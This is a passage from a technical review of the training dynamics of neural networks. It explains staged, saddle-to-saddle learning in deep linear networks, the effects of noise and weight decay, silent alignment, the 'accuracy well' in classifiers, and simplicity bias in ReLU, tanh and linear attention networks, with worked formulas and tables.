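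$$\lambda_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,(1 - \eta^2 e^2) .$$

Gradient flow keeps the imbalance $\lambda$ constant because terms of order $\eta^2$ are negligible. With finite steps, the imbalance shrinks as long as there is error, and larger steps shrink it faster. In ordinary training, the imbalance stops shrinking once the network fits the data.

Label noise keeps the imbalance decaying. In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights on randomly drawn examples. They added $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ at random to the correct output at every step. The error then never settles below about $\sigma$, and by the formula above the imbalance decays at a rate of about $\eta^2\sigma^2$ per step. With $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$, it falls by a factor of $e$ in 10,000 steps.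 For a very wide network with lazy starting weights, they prove that the first layer shrinks until every hidden unit has left the lazy regime, and that the units then turn towards the target. The time needed to leave the lazy regime also scales as $1/(\eta^2\sigma^2)$.

The proof doesn't show that label noise brings back the stages, because its network has a single output and so only one mode. Even with several modes, a lazy network would fit all of them long before its imbalance had decayed. With $\lambda = 10$ in the example, fitting takes a few dozen steps. Label noise would then change the network's internal directions after the loss had fallen. Zhang and colleagues did find that randomly changing 5 to 20 per cent of the labels during training raised the test accuracy of image classifiers by around 1.5 per cent.

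Sampling different examples at each step also adds noise when every label is correct. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* derives its strength for aligned and balanced weights. If each step uses a batch of $B$ examples and the labels carry noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the variance that the noise adds to a mode per unit of time is

$$D(m) = \frac{\eta}{B}\,L^2\left(2(s-m)^2 + \sigma^2\right) m^{4(L-1)/L} .$$

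Without label noise, $D$ is exactly $2\eta/B$ times the square of the growth rate in the mode equation. It is therefore zero when the mode is absent and when the network has learned it completely, and it peaks when learning is fastest. This happens when the mode reaches half its target strength with two layers, and 60 per cent with four. The paper presents the peak as a way to predict when a mode will be learned, but it gives no earlier warning than the learning curve.

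In the paper's experiments, SGD learned the modes in the same order as full gradient descent but took longer. The results matched the formula well even though the weights were not fully balanced or aligned. The timing was less accurate. In one comparison, SGD took 200 units of time to learn all the modes, while a simulation of the continuous equation with noise took 30. With label noise, a mode keeps fluctuating around its target with a variance proportional to $\eta/B$.

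Noise can matter more when many solutions fit the data equally well. The same paper cites 2021 work by Pesme and colleagues in which SGD noise led diagonal linear networks to sparser solutions than gradient flow finds. Zhang and colleagues cite other studies in which large learning rates pushed networks from lazy to rich training. Those studies are consistent with $\lambda$ shrinking as the learning rate grows, but that is only one possible route from lazy to rich training.

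### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty of $\kappa/2$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Each weight then also shrinks at a rate of $\kappa$, and a balanced mode in a two-layer network follows

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2m\,(s - \kappa - m) .$$

Under the penalty, each mode behaves as if its target strength were $s - \kappa$. Modes weaker than $\kappa$ shrink towards zero, and the others settle below their true strength. With $\kappa = 0.5$ and $m_0 = 0.001$, the example modes reach half of their reduced strengths at times 1.17, 2.44 and 6.21, so the weakest is delayed most. With $\kappa = 1.5$, the network never learns the weakest mode. The penalty also makes the imbalance decay as $e^{-2\kappa t}$, which moves an unbalanced network towards the rich regime.

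In deeper networks, small starting weights and weight decay can together prevent a mode from being learned. With three layers, a small weight $w$ in a mode of strength $s$ grows only if $sw$ is larger than the weight decay penalty $\kappa$. Starting from $w = 0.1$, a penalty of $\kappa = 0.15$ stops the mode of strength 1 but not those of strength 2 and 4. Halving the starting weights would stop the mode of strength 2 as well. Without the penalty, smaller starting weights would only delay learning.

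Once a mode has vanished, SGD noise can't revive it, because $D(0) = 0$. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* cites a related 2023 result by Wang and Jacot that SGD noise can't raise the rank of a deep linear network, while noise of equal size in every direction can.

### The conditions compared

The entries below are for whitened inputs, and "drop" means a mode's growth from 10 to 90 per cent of its final strength.

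| Condition | Order of the modes | Gaps between stages | Sharpness of the drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller starting weights | Strongest first, if all start equal | Longer, by a logarithm with two layers and by a power with more | Same duration, but clearer plateaus between them |
| More layers | Strongest first, but more sensitive to unequal starts | Much longer | Shorter drops for strong modes |
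| Large imbalance between layers | None | None, unless the large layer blocks directions the target needs | Smooth exponential curve, or a fast partial fit followed by a delay |
| Greater width, $\gamma < 1$ | None | None | Smooth exponential curve |
| Greater width, $\gamma > 1$ | Strongest first, proved only in part for deep networks | Longer | Clearer plateaus between drops |
| Larger stable steps | Little change | Little change in training time, fewer steps | Little change, though imbalance shrinks faster |
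| Noise from sampling examples | Unchanged in experiments | Longer | Most noise where the drop is steepest |
| Label noise | No result for several modes | No result for several modes | Learned modes keep fluctuating |
| Weight decay | Strongest first, weakest modes removed | Longer | Slower drops with two layers |

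## What the network settles before its loss falls

During the first plateau, the outputs stay close to zero and the loss hardly moves, but the weights change in ways that affect much of later training. The network's input and output directions turn towards those of the target. A classifier may also start to rank the right class first on most examples, though further training can undo this, sometimes completely. Both effects follow from the linear equations that hold while the weights are small.

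### Directions turn while the outputs stay near zero

As long as the product $M$ is negligible, mode $k$'s weight vectors follow $da_k/dt = s_k b_k$ and $db_k/dt = s_k a_k$, as in the escape from the first saddle. The solution is simplest from the start in the proof by Martin and colleagues, with the second layer at zero and the first at $\sqrt{2\rho}$ times a random matrix with orthogonal rows. Let $g_k$ be the hidden vector to which that matrix sends the input direction $v_k$. Then

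$$a_k = \sqrt{2\rho}\,\cosh(s_k t)\, g_k, \qquad b_k = \sqrt{2\rho}\,\sinh(s_k t)\, g_k ,$$

where $\cosh x$ and $\sinh x$ are half the sum and half the difference of $e^x$ and $e^{-x}$. The part of $M$ that takes an input along $v_j$ to an output along $u_k$ is

$$b_k \cdot a_j = 2\rho\,(g_k \cdot g_j)\,\sinh(s_k t)\cosh(s_j t).$$

The starting scale $\rho$ appears only as an overall factor. A smaller $\rho$ makes $M$ smaller at any given time but does not change its directions, so the alignment time does not depend on $\rho$.

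When there are as many hidden units as inputs, the vectors $g_k$ are at right angles to each other and the directions are correct from the start. In a narrower hidden layer the vectors overlap, so the directions have to turn. The table shows an example with $\rho = 10^{-12}$ and two modes of strengths 2 and 1, whose hidden vectors each have squared length 0.5 and meet at 60 degrees. It compares the strongest mode of $M$ with the strongest mode of the target.

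| Time | Error in output direction | Error in input direction | Strength of the mode in $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just after 0 | 23° | 33° | Near 0 |
| 1 | 10° | 13° | $1.4 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| 2 | 3.9° | 4.0° | $7.5 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 4 | 0.5° | 0.5° | $2.2 \times 10^{-6}$ |

By $t = 4$ the directions are almost exact, but the loss has fallen by only about four millionths from 2.5. The strong mode reaches half strength at about $t = 7.4$. With $\rho = 10^{-24}$ it would do so at about $t = 14.3$, but the angles in the table would be the same.

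The angles shrink roughly like $e^{-(s_1 - s_2)t}$, because the strong mode outgrows the weak one at that rate. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that, as $\rho$ goes to zero, the squared distance between the space spanned by the top $k$ directions of $M$ and the corresponding space for the target is at most of order $e^{-2(s_k - s_{k+1})t}$. Modes of similar strength therefore take longest to separate. The result also means that the modes of $M$ are in the right order while they are all still tiny.

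Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021). In their account, the neural tangent kernel takes on its final structure while it is small and the loss is still flat, and afterwards only its overall size grows. They showed this for homogeneous networks with small starting weights and whitened data. In a homogeneous network, multiplying all the weights by some factor multiplies the output by a power of that factor. They analysed the effect directly in linear networks.

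Their account has a surprising consequence. If the kernel is $g(t)K$ for a fixed matrix $K$ and a growing number $g(t)$, the outputs $f$ on the training examples follow

$$\frac{df}{dt} = g(t)\,K\,(y - f).$$

The factor $g(t)$ changes the speed of training but not its path. The network therefore ends up where it would have ended with the fixed kernel $K$ from the start. Such a network has changed its internal directions, which makes its training rich, yet its final function is the one that kernel regression would find using the trained network's own kernel. (Kernel regression is a standard method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between examples.)

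### Two timescales

Unlike alignment, the wait before the loss falls depends on $\rho$. While a mode of strength $s$ is small, its size in $M$ is about $\rho e^{2st}$. If we measure time in multiples of $\ln(1/\rho)$, so that $t = u\ln(1/\rho)$, this size becomes

$$\rho\, e^{2su\ln(1/\rho)} = \rho^{\,1 - 2su}.$$

As $\rho$ shrinks, this goes to zero for modes with $s < 1/(2u)$. For stronger modes it grows without limit, so they have left the linear phase and reached their targets. This explains the threshold $1/(2u)$ in the earlier proof that training passes from saddle to saddle.

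Martin and colleagues combine the two results. Alignment takes a time of order one, and visible learning takes a time of order $\ln(1/\rho)$, so if the start is small enough, the directions settle in a small early part of the plateau. In the limit, all the remaining loss comes from modes the network has yet to learn, and none from misdirected modes. The proofs assume two layers, whitened inputs and the structured start described above. Most also let the numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs grow in proportion, with a target whose number of modes grows too.

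They checked the theory with 500 inputs, 500 outputs, 375 hidden units and a target with 275 modes, averaging ten runs of gradient descent. Since the hidden layer had more units than the target had modes, the output directions of $M$ spanned the right space almost at once, and they tracked alignment on the input side. As $\rho$ got smaller, the alignment errors plotted against $t$ approached a single predicted curve, while the loss stayed flat for longer. The loss curves approached a single curve when plotted against $t/\ln(1/\rho)$. Histograms of the learned strengths showed the strongest modes growing first.

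Alignment and the fall in loss overlap much more at larger values of $\rho$. When the hidden layer has room for every mode, Martin and colleagues prove that the alignment error eventually shrinks about as fast as $e^{-2s_{\min}t}$, where $s_{\min}$ is the smallest strength in the target. In one of their simulations, the strengths ran from 0.35 to 2 and $\rho$ was $10^{-5}$. Under the threshold rule, the first mode appears near $t = 2.9$, when $e^{-0.7t}$ has fallen only to 0.13. The strongest modes therefore begin to lower the loss while the weakest directions are still turning. Another simulation used $\rho = 10^{-40}$ to show the learned strengths close to their limiting behaviour.

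Narrow networks align even more slowly. If the hidden layer can't hold all the target's modes, the network has to separate the modes just above the cutoff from those just below it, and these modes all grow at nearly the same rate. If the mode strengths span a continuous range, the alignment error falls only as $1/t$.

### Raw inputs and deeper networks

When the inputs are not whitened, the error that drives learning is $C - M\Sigma$. Near the origin, $M\Sigma$ is negligible, so the network aligns with the directions of the input–output correlation matrix $C$. Martin and colleagues therefore expect early alignment without whitening too, though their proofs don't cover that case.

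But the network has to end at $C\Sigma^{-1}$, whose directions may differ from those of $C$. Suppose the correct output is $x_1 + x_2$ and the inputs are uncorrelated, with variances 4 and 1. The target's input direction is at 45 degrees to the first axis, while that of the correlation matrix, $C = (4, 1)$, is at 14 degrees. A network with a very small start turns silently to 14 degrees and has to turn the other 31 degrees while its loss is falling. This fits the finding in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* that non-whitened data can weaken silent alignment.

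Adding layers removes the separation of timescales for another reason. In a network with $L$ layers, weights of small size $\alpha$ change at a rate of order $\alpha^{L-2}$ relative to their size. For two layers, this rate is of order one however small $\alpha$ is, so alignment doesn't take longer as $\alpha$ shrinks. For three or more layers, small weights change direction as slowly as they grow.

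Martin and colleagues report that Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan found numerically that alignment still came before growth in deeper networks with a single output, but no longer on a separate timescale. Nobody has yet proved which happens first in deeper networks in general.

Even for two layers, Martin and colleagues suggest a possible practical use for the result, which they did not test. People often adjust the step size during training based on the loss. If they change it during a plateau because nothing seems to be happening, they could disturb the alignment.

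### How a correct classifier can form and then disappear

A network can have nearly perfect directions and still classify badly, because its choice of class also depends on how the modes combine. A classifier gives each input one score per class and chooses the class with the highest score. Multiplying all the scores by a millionth doesn't change the choice, so accuracy, the fraction of examples classified correctly, can rise or fall while the outputs are still tiny. The squared loss depends on the sizes of the scores, so it barely changes when this happens.

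In two-layer networks, Gusev and colleagues trace the changes in accuracy to the relative sizes of the modes. Give every weight an independent Gaussian starting value with variance $\sigma^2$, and let there be $H$ hidden units. While the weights are small, each mode's vectors are

$$a_k = a_k(0)\cosh(s_k t) + b_k(0)\sinh(s_k t), \qquad b_k = b_k(0)\cosh(s_k t) + a_k(0)\sinh(s_k t).$$

When we average $b_k \cdot a_k$ over random starts, the terms that mix $a_k(0)$ with $b_k(0)$ vanish and the others each contribute $H\sigma^2\sinh(s_k t)\cosh(s_k t)$. The parts of $M$ that link different modes average to zero. Since $2\sinh x\cosh x = \sinh 2x$, the average product is

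$$\overline{M}(t) = H\sigma^2 \sum_k \sinh(2 s_k t)\, u_k v_k^\top .$$

For small $t$, $\sinh(2s_k t)$ is close to $2s_k t$, so the average is approximately $2H\sigma^2 t$ times the target, a tiny copy with every mode in the right proportion. As $t$ grows, the stronger modes become too large relative to the weaker ones. For strengths 2 and 1, where the correct ratio is 2, the ratio in $\overline{M}$ is 2.04 at $t = 0.1$, 3.1 at $t = 0.5$, 7.5 at $t = 1$ and about 55 at $t = 2$.

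To see what this does to a classifier, suppose there are two classes and these two modes have output directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$. Take an input with a component of 1 along each mode's input direction. The full target gives the scores

$$2\,(0.6,\ 0.8) + 1\,(0.8,\ -0.6) = (2,\ 1),$$

so the first class wins. If the strong mode is $r$ times as large as the weak one, the scores are proportional to $(0.6r + 0.8,\ 0.8r - 0.6)$, and the first class wins only if $r$ is below 7.

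In a very wide network started with $H\sigma^2 = 10^{-6}$, the classifier is right at first but switches to the wrong class at $t = 0.96$, when the ratio passes 7. The loss has not visibly fallen by then, and the strong mode reaches half strength only at about $t = 3.8$. The classifier becomes right again at about $t = 6.8$, when the strong mode has stopped growing at 2 and the weak mode has grown past 0.29, bringing the ratio back below 7.

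Gusev and colleagues call this pattern in a classifier's accuracy an accuracy well. The well can appear only if the network first reaches the correct proportions, which a single random start may prevent. Relative to the target, they estimate an error of order $1/(\sqrt{H}\,t)$ from random variation and one of order $t^2$ from the uneven growth of the modes. With 10,000 hidden units at $t = 0.1$, these are of order 0.1 and 0.01. With 100 units, the first is of order 1, so random variation can still determine many of the classifications. The early classifier therefore improves with width.

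### Two layers

For two layers and inputs that are whitened up to a constant factor, Gusev and colleagues prove that this happens in the limit where $\sigma$ goes to zero first and the width then goes to infinity. With probability tending to one, the network has the accuracy of the full target at one time and the accuracy of the strongest mode alone (or of all the modes tied for strongest) at a later time. Throughout this period, the outputs and the change in loss remain vanishingly small. The theorem requires a clear gap between the strongest mode and the rest, and between the top scores and their competitors. If there are enough hidden units for the whole target, the network eventually recovers the target's accuracy and keeps it. They take this last step from an existing convergence theorem for two-layer networks.

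Accuracy falls midway through training only if the strongest mode classifies worse than the full target. To see whether this is typical, Gusev and colleagues calculated both accuracies for five standard image datasets after whitening the training images.

| Data set | Full target | Strongest mode alone |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 85.9% | 20.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 83.1% | 20.0% |
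| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 77.0% | 19.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 48.7% | 18.0% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 44.2% | 1.9% |

A network with one mode can predict only two classes, which explains the right-hand column. Every score vector is a positive or negative multiple of the same output direction, so the class with the largest entry in that direction has the highest score when the multiple is positive, and the class with the smallest entry does when it is negative. If all classes are equally common, such a classifier gets at most about 20 per cent right with ten classes and 2 per cent with a hundred. A product with a single dominant mode is therefore almost bound to classify badly on data with many classes.

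The order can reverse in small cases. Gusev and colleagues construct eight points in three classes for which the strongest mode alone classifies six correctly and the full target only five. With such data, the same growth of the strongest mode would raise accuracy.

### Random maps and permutations

The most extreme well occurs when the network has to memorise a random map. There are $p$ possible inputs and $p$ possible outputs, each represented by a vector with a single 1, and each input is assigned an output at random. Some outputs are assigned to several inputs and others to none. The target has one mode for each output in use, with strength $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of inputs assigned to that output.

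Gusev and colleagues prove that accuracy rises to 100 per cent, collapses to 0 and later returns to 100 per cent for good. Their result holds in the limit where $\sigma$ first goes to zero and the problem then grows, with $H$ in proportion to $p$. The return requires $H/p$ above $1 - 1/e$, about 0.63. A random map uses about that fraction of the outputs, so above this threshold the network has enough hidden units for every mode.

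The average product doesn't collapse here. For every input, its only non-zero score is the correct one at all times. The errors come from random variation that the stronger modes amplify. Suppose that four inputs share output A, which gives a mode of strength 2, and a single input has output B, with strength 1. After the first unit of time or so, the input for B has a correct score of about $\tfrac12 H\sigma^2 e^{2t}$. Its score for A should be zero, but the weight vectors of the two modes overlap slightly by chance, which gives this score a typical size of $\tfrac12\sqrt{H}\sigma^2 e^{3t}$. The size of the wrong score relative to the right one is therefore

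$$\frac{e^{t}}{\sqrt{H}} .$$

With 10,000 hidden units, the ratio is about 3 per cent at $t = 1$ and reaches 1 at $t = 4.6$. The wrong score is as likely to be negative as positive, but in a large problem many outputs have faster modes, and some of their scores will almost surely be positive. Only inputs with the most popular outputs avoid this, and their share of all inputs shrinks toward zero as the problem grows.

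For accuracy to reach its lowest point in such a collapse before the loss begins to fall, the starting weights must be very small. At $t = 4.6$ the mode for A has grown to about $\tfrac12 H^3\sigma^2$. With 10,000 hidden units, this is still small only if $\sigma$ is well below one millionth.

In a permutation, every output belongs to exactly one input, so all the strengths equal 1. No mode outgrows another, and the right proportions persist. Gusev and colleagues prove that with two layers, in the same limit, accuracy never decreases and stays at 100 per cent once it gets there. This holds even if the network has too few hidden units (fewer than inputs) to reproduce the permutation exactly, in which case its loss must stay above zero.

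### One layer, and three or more

A single layer of weights moves in a straight line from its starting matrix to $T$. Once the layer and $T$ assign an example to the same class, they continue to do so, because the difference between that class's score and any other is a weighted average of two positive numbers, the difference at that moment and the difference under $T$. Accuracy can therefore fall only on examples that $T$ misclassifies. Gusev and colleagues conclude that the total drop can't exceed the error rate of $T$, which is 14.1 per cent for whitened MNIST.

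Accuracy also rises early in one-layer networks, so depth is not needed for it to rise before the loss falls. From a small initialization of size $\sigma$, all changes in predicted class happen within a time of order $\sigma$, when only a fraction of order $\sigma$ of the possible reduction in loss has occurred. Networks with two or more layers, however, can later lose most of that accuracy during training.

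For three or more layers, Gusev and colleagues prove the rise and the collapse when the strongest mode is unique. The rise follows from the same averaging over hidden units, and the proof of the collapse uses the rank-one escape from the origin that Jacot and colleagues established. With more than three layers, the theorem holds with probability at least one half, a limit that also comes from Jacot and colleagues' result. Nobody has proved the recovery from an ordinary random start, because training might end at a saddle. The recovery does follow when the weights start aligned and balanced, because every mode then reaches its target under the mode equation.

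| Linear network | Early rise | Collapse | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | Proved | Proved to be at most the target's error rate | Proved |
| Two layers | Proved | Proved if the strongest mode classifies worse | Proved with enough hidden units |
| Two layers, permutation | Proved | Proved not to happen | Not needed |
| Three or more layers, one strongest mode | Proved in part beyond three layers | Proved in part beyond three layers | Proved only from an aligned start |
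| Three layers, permutation | Observed | Observed | Observed |

The last row shows that the well can appear in deeper networks even when all modes are equally strong. With three layers and a permutation, it deepened as the network got wider. A plausible reason is that unequal starts matter more in deeper networks, so a mode that starts slightly ahead by chance can be learned before others of equal strength. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a single strongest mode.

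Both the accuracy-well paper and the one by Martin and colleagues are preprints from October 2026, so other researchers have had little time to check them. The accuracy-well proofs alone fill about 90 pages. Gusev and colleagues state that they used generative AI extensively, including for the proofs, and checked the arguments themselves. The formula for the average product and the one-layer result are easy to verify by hand, but the theorems for random maps and deeper networks are not.

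### Experiments on images

Gusev and colleagues found wells in linear networks with two and three layers on MNIST, and also in networks that the theorems don't cover: ReLU networks on MNIST and convolutional networks with two and five hidden layers on CIFAR-10. The ReLU networks showed the same pattern in five runs from different random starts. Most of these experiments used cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, instead of the squared loss in the theory.

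Accuracy typically rose while the loss showed no visible change, then fell into a well, reaching its lowest point around the time the loss began to fall noticeably. Wider networks usually had better early classifiers and deeper wells. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on new images closely followed accuracy on the training images through the rise, fall and recovery, so the early classifier had not merely memorised its examples. On MNIST, the well appeared with SGD, with and without momentum, and with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The drop was smaller with Adam, but the optimizers were not compared systematically.

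Gusev and colleagues looked for the cause in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. Near the bottom of the well, fewer hidden units contributed to the differences between class scores, and the predictions concentrated on fewer classes. Both measures rose again as accuracy recovered. A linear network with one dominant mode would behave the same way, but other mechanisms could also make a network temporarily favour a few classes. Gusev and colleagues present their explanation for nonlinear networks as a hypothesis.

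The early classifier was sometimes better than the final one. Narrow two-layer networks trained on random maps reached very high accuracy early, but long training to minimise the squared loss left them with much lower accuracy, even though the loss was far smaller. A network with fewer hidden units than the target has modes ends up with only the strongest modes. Early in training, however, the product of its weight matrices is a faint, noisy copy of the whole target, which can be enough to give the correct answer the highest score.

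## Stages in nonlinear networks and in attention

The saddles of a deep linear network correspond to sets of modes. Nonlinear networks don't have these modes, but their loss can still fall in stages. One source of saddles doesn't depend on linearity. Wherever a small network has zero gradient, a larger network of the same kind also has a point of zero gradient. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) prove this for fully connected, convolutional and attention networks in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*. They use it to explain why these networks often learn simple solutions first, meaning those that need few units.

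### How a small network sits inside a larger one

Zhang and colleagues write the output of a layer as a sum over its units,

$$\sum_i \phi(x; u_i)\, v_i ,$$

where $u_i$ are the weights into unit $i$, $v_i$ are the weights out of it, and $\phi$ is the function that the unit computes. In a fully connected layer, a unit is a hidden neuron. A convolutional layer slides small patterns of weights, called kernels, across an image or signal, and each kernel is a unit. An attention layer lets a model combine information from different positions in a text. It does this with several attention heads, and each head is a unit.

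If a network with a single ReLU unit has reached a point of zero gradient, adding a second unit whose weights are all zero gives a wider network that is also at a point of zero gradient. The new unit outputs zero, so the network's output and the first unit's gradient stay the same, and the new unit's outgoing weight has zero gradient. The new unit's incoming weights also have zero gradient because their gradient contains the outgoing weight as a factor.

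The extra unit can be zero, or it can copy the first unit's incoming weights and take over part of its outgoing weight. With ReLU, the copy can also be scaled up or down, since ReLU(2z) equals 2 ReLU(z). In a linear layer, the extra unit can combine the weights of several existing units. Fukumizu and Amari described the zero unit and the equal copy in 2000. Zhang and colleagues added the scaled copy and the combination, which matter because training often passes close to the points these constructions produce.

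The best solution of a small network can become a local minimum of a larger network's loss rather than a saddle, although Zhang and colleagues cite earlier proofs that it becomes a saddle under mild conditions.

Their other theorem concerns the paths between these points. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. Likewise, a zero unit stays zero, proportional ReLU units stay proportional, and linear units with linearly dependent weights stay linearly dependent. A network with 50 such units can therefore behave like a network with one or two as long as these relations hold. If a small push at a saddle breaks just one of these relations, the network gains one effective unit and moves towards a solution of the next larger network.

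| Network | Unit | What increases from stage to stage | Weights during an early plateau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fully connected | Neuron | Rank | All units combine a few directions |
| Linear, convolutional | Kernel | Number of effective kernels | All kernels combine a few patterns |
| ReLU, fully connected | Neuron | Number of kinks in the function | Units lie along a few rays |
| ReLU, convolutional | Kernel | Number of effective kernels | Kernels lie along a few rays |
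| Linear attention | Head | Number of effective heads | A few heads are large, the rest near zero |

Both theorems hold for any training data and any number of layers, but they show only that a route through the saddles exists. A randomly initialized network does not start on this route, because no two of its units are exactly alike, so it has to move close to the route during training. For that step, Zhang and colleagues rely on approximate arguments about two-layer networks and on simulations.

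### Two reasons why few units grow at first

In a two-layer linear network, the weights' growth rate depends on their direction. All units grow fastest along the strongest mode, so they come to act as a single unit. Zhang and colleagues show that if the weights start at size $\epsilon$, then by the time they reach ordinary size along the strongest mode, their size along the next is about $\epsilon^{1 - s_2/s_1}$. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ and a second mode 90 per cent as strong as the first, that size is 0.25, so the network doesn't come close to the saddle.

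In other networks, the growth rate depends on the unit. If $\phi$ is quadratic in the incoming weights, units that start larger grow at a faster relative rate. The simplest equation with this property is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^2, \qquad v(t) = \frac{1}{1/v(0) - t} .$$

If two units start at 0.001 and 0.0008, the smaller has reached only 0.004 when the larger reaches 1, at $t = 999$. Under exponential growth, $dv/dt = v$, their ratio would stay at 0.8 and they would become large together. Zhang and colleagues derive the same separation for the full quadratic equations, where the other units are still of order $\epsilon$ when one reaches ordinary size.

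This account also predicts that training can have stages without starting near a saddle. Zhang and colleagues started a linear network from large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss immediately fell exponentially, levelled off, and then fell again in S-shaped steps as the perturbation grew. When the rank of the large weights matched the target's, the loss fell in one fast exponential drop. The network still learned low-rank weights, as in rich training, so a smooth exponential loss curve does not prove that training was lazy.

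### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

One of their simulations shows how a ReLU network can have a stage that a linear one lacks. The two training examples are the input $(1, 0.5)$ with answer 1 and the input $(-1, 2)$ with answer −1. A linear network with a single output would have no saddle between the origin and the minimum, but a ReLU network with 50 hidden units paused halfway.

The two inputs are at right angles, so we can estimate the timing by hand. Units with a negative outgoing weight grow along the second input at a rate equal to its length, about 2.24. Units with a positive outgoing weight grow along the first input, also at a rate equal to its length, about 1.12. Starting from weights near $10^{-6}$, the two groups take roughly 6 and 12 units of time to reach ordinary size. The network therefore fits the second example first, plateaus at half its initial loss, and then fits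 the first example. During the plateau, the large incoming weights all lie along one ray, and by the end of training they lie along two.

In 2025, Kunin and colleagues developed this picture into a general procedure called Alternating Gradient Flows. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (Rawal and DeWeese, 2026) summarises the procedure as dividing the training of two-layer networks from small weights into slow alignment and rapid growth. It predicts which features appear, when they appear and how large they become. In the example, once the network has fitted the second input, only the error on the first remains. The small units turn towards the first input during the plateau, then grow quickly and remove the error.

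Li and colleagues' greedy low-rank learning has the same structure, but with directions of a matrix instead of units. Kumar and Haupt turned the idea into a training method for deep networks called Neuron Pursuit. It starts with one neuron per layer, trains the network, adds neurons with carefully chosen weights, and retrains the whole network. Zhang and colleagues see their work as explaining why ordinary gradient descent behaves like Alternating Gradient Flows.

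Adding few units at a time doesn't always lead to a good solution. Zhang and colleagues cite studies of two-layer ReLU networks in which the incoming weights settled on a small set of misleading directions. Fitting the data required weights spread over many directions, so this early simplicity made the problem harder.

### The first escape in deep ReLU networks

With more layers, most results cover only the escape from the origin. Near the origin, the loss of a deep ReLU network with $L$ layers is roughly a constant plus a term that grows by a factor of $2^L$ when all the weights double. Under this approximation, the direction of the full weight vector evolves separately from its size. An escape direction is one that the weight vector settles into and keeps growing along, and each has its own speed.

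Bantzis, Simon and Jacot study the fastest escape direction in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (ICLR 2026). Their main result, according to the abstract, is that the first singular value of the weight matrix in layer $\ell$ is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times as large as any other. This minimum ratio would be 2 in layer 16 and 3 in layer 81, so later layers come closer to having rank one.

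The theorem itself is weaker than the abstract. It bounds the share of a layer's squared singular values that lies outside the first one by

$$\frac{8c}{\sqrt{\ell} - c} \qquad \text{for } \ell > c^2 ,$$

where $c$ depends on the data and on the escape speed. The sizes of the inputs and the initial errors set an upper limit on this speed. If the fastest escape reaches half that limit, $c$ is about 2.4 and the theorem applies from layer 6 onwards. But a share can never exceed 1, and the bound drops below 1 only from layer 450. For networks of ordinary depth, the theorem therefore supports a trend towards lower rank, but often gives no useful number.

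The trend is plausible because extra layers can carry a single non-negative signal without changing it. The paper proves that adding layers of this kind never lowers the best escape speed. In one of its examples, the first weight matrix has rank two in the fastest escape direction and all later ones have rank one, whereas every layer would have rank one in a deep linear network.

Ordinary rank is thus a poor measure of simplicity for these networks. Bantzis and colleagues instead use bottleneck rank, the smallest number of dimensions through which the network could pass its information at some point between input and output. They conjecture that training visits saddles of increasing bottleneck rank, but prove nothing about later saddles. Their theorem also covers only the fastest escape, and training from a random start may follow a slower one.

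### The first escape with smooth activations

Functions such as tanh are nearly linear for small inputs, so much more of the linear theory carries over to the first plateau. Rawal and DeWeese show that the imbalance between two layers' squared weights, which is constant in a deep linear network, changes under another activation function $\sigma$ at a rate that depends on

$$z\sigma'(z) - \sigma(z) .$$

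This is zero for linear and ReLU units. For tanh it is about $-\tfrac23 z^3$, whose magnitude is only 0.0007 at $z = 0.1$, so the layers keep nearly the same balance during the first escape.

They use this result to calculate how long the first plateau lasts in networks with a single output. Suppose that the first $r$ layers start with weights of size $\epsilon$ and the others start at ordinary size. Let $\Gamma$ be the length of the vector of correlations between the answer and the inputs. Apart from constant factors, the escape time is

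$$\frac{1}{\Gamma} \ \text{ for } r = 1, \qquad \frac{\ln(1/\epsilon)}{\Gamma} \ \text{ for } r = 2, \qquad \frac{\epsilon^{-(r-2)}}{\Gamma} \ \text{ for } r \ge 3 .$$

These are the same laws as for deep linear networks, but with the number of small layers in place of the total depth. For a six-layer network with $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\Gamma = 1$, the formula gives about 4.6 if two layers are small, 100 if three are, and $10^8$ if all six are.

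The network may also learn several features at once during this escape. Suppose the inputs are independent with equal variance and the correct answer is $2\tanh(x_1) + \tanh(x_2)$. Near the origin, learning depends only on the linear correlation between the inputs and the answer, which points along $(2, 1)$. The network therefore starts using both features at the same time, in a ratio of 2 to 1, although one is twice as strong. A linear network with one output would do the same. If the answer is $x_1x_2$, each input's correlation with the answer is zero and the theory doesn't apply.

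Training after this escape may differ from the linear case. Two proportional ReLU units can merge into one, but two proportional tanh units usually can't, because $\tanh(2z)$ and $2\tanh(z)$ are different functions. The early rank-one weights therefore don't put a tanh network on a path to the next saddle. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. When they simulated a tanh network, the theory could not predict what happened after the first drop.

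### Linear attention trained on regression

For attention, the clearest results come from a task in which the model has to infer a rule from its prompt. Each prompt contains example inputs $x_n$ with answers $y_n = w \cdot x_n$, followed by a new input $x_q$ without an answer. The vector $w$ changes from prompt to prompt, so the model can't store it in its weights.

Linear attention leaves out the softmax, the function that ordinary attention uses to turn scores into positive weights that sum to one. If we keep only the weights that help with this task, head $i$ has a number $v_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a query vector $q_i$. The prediction is

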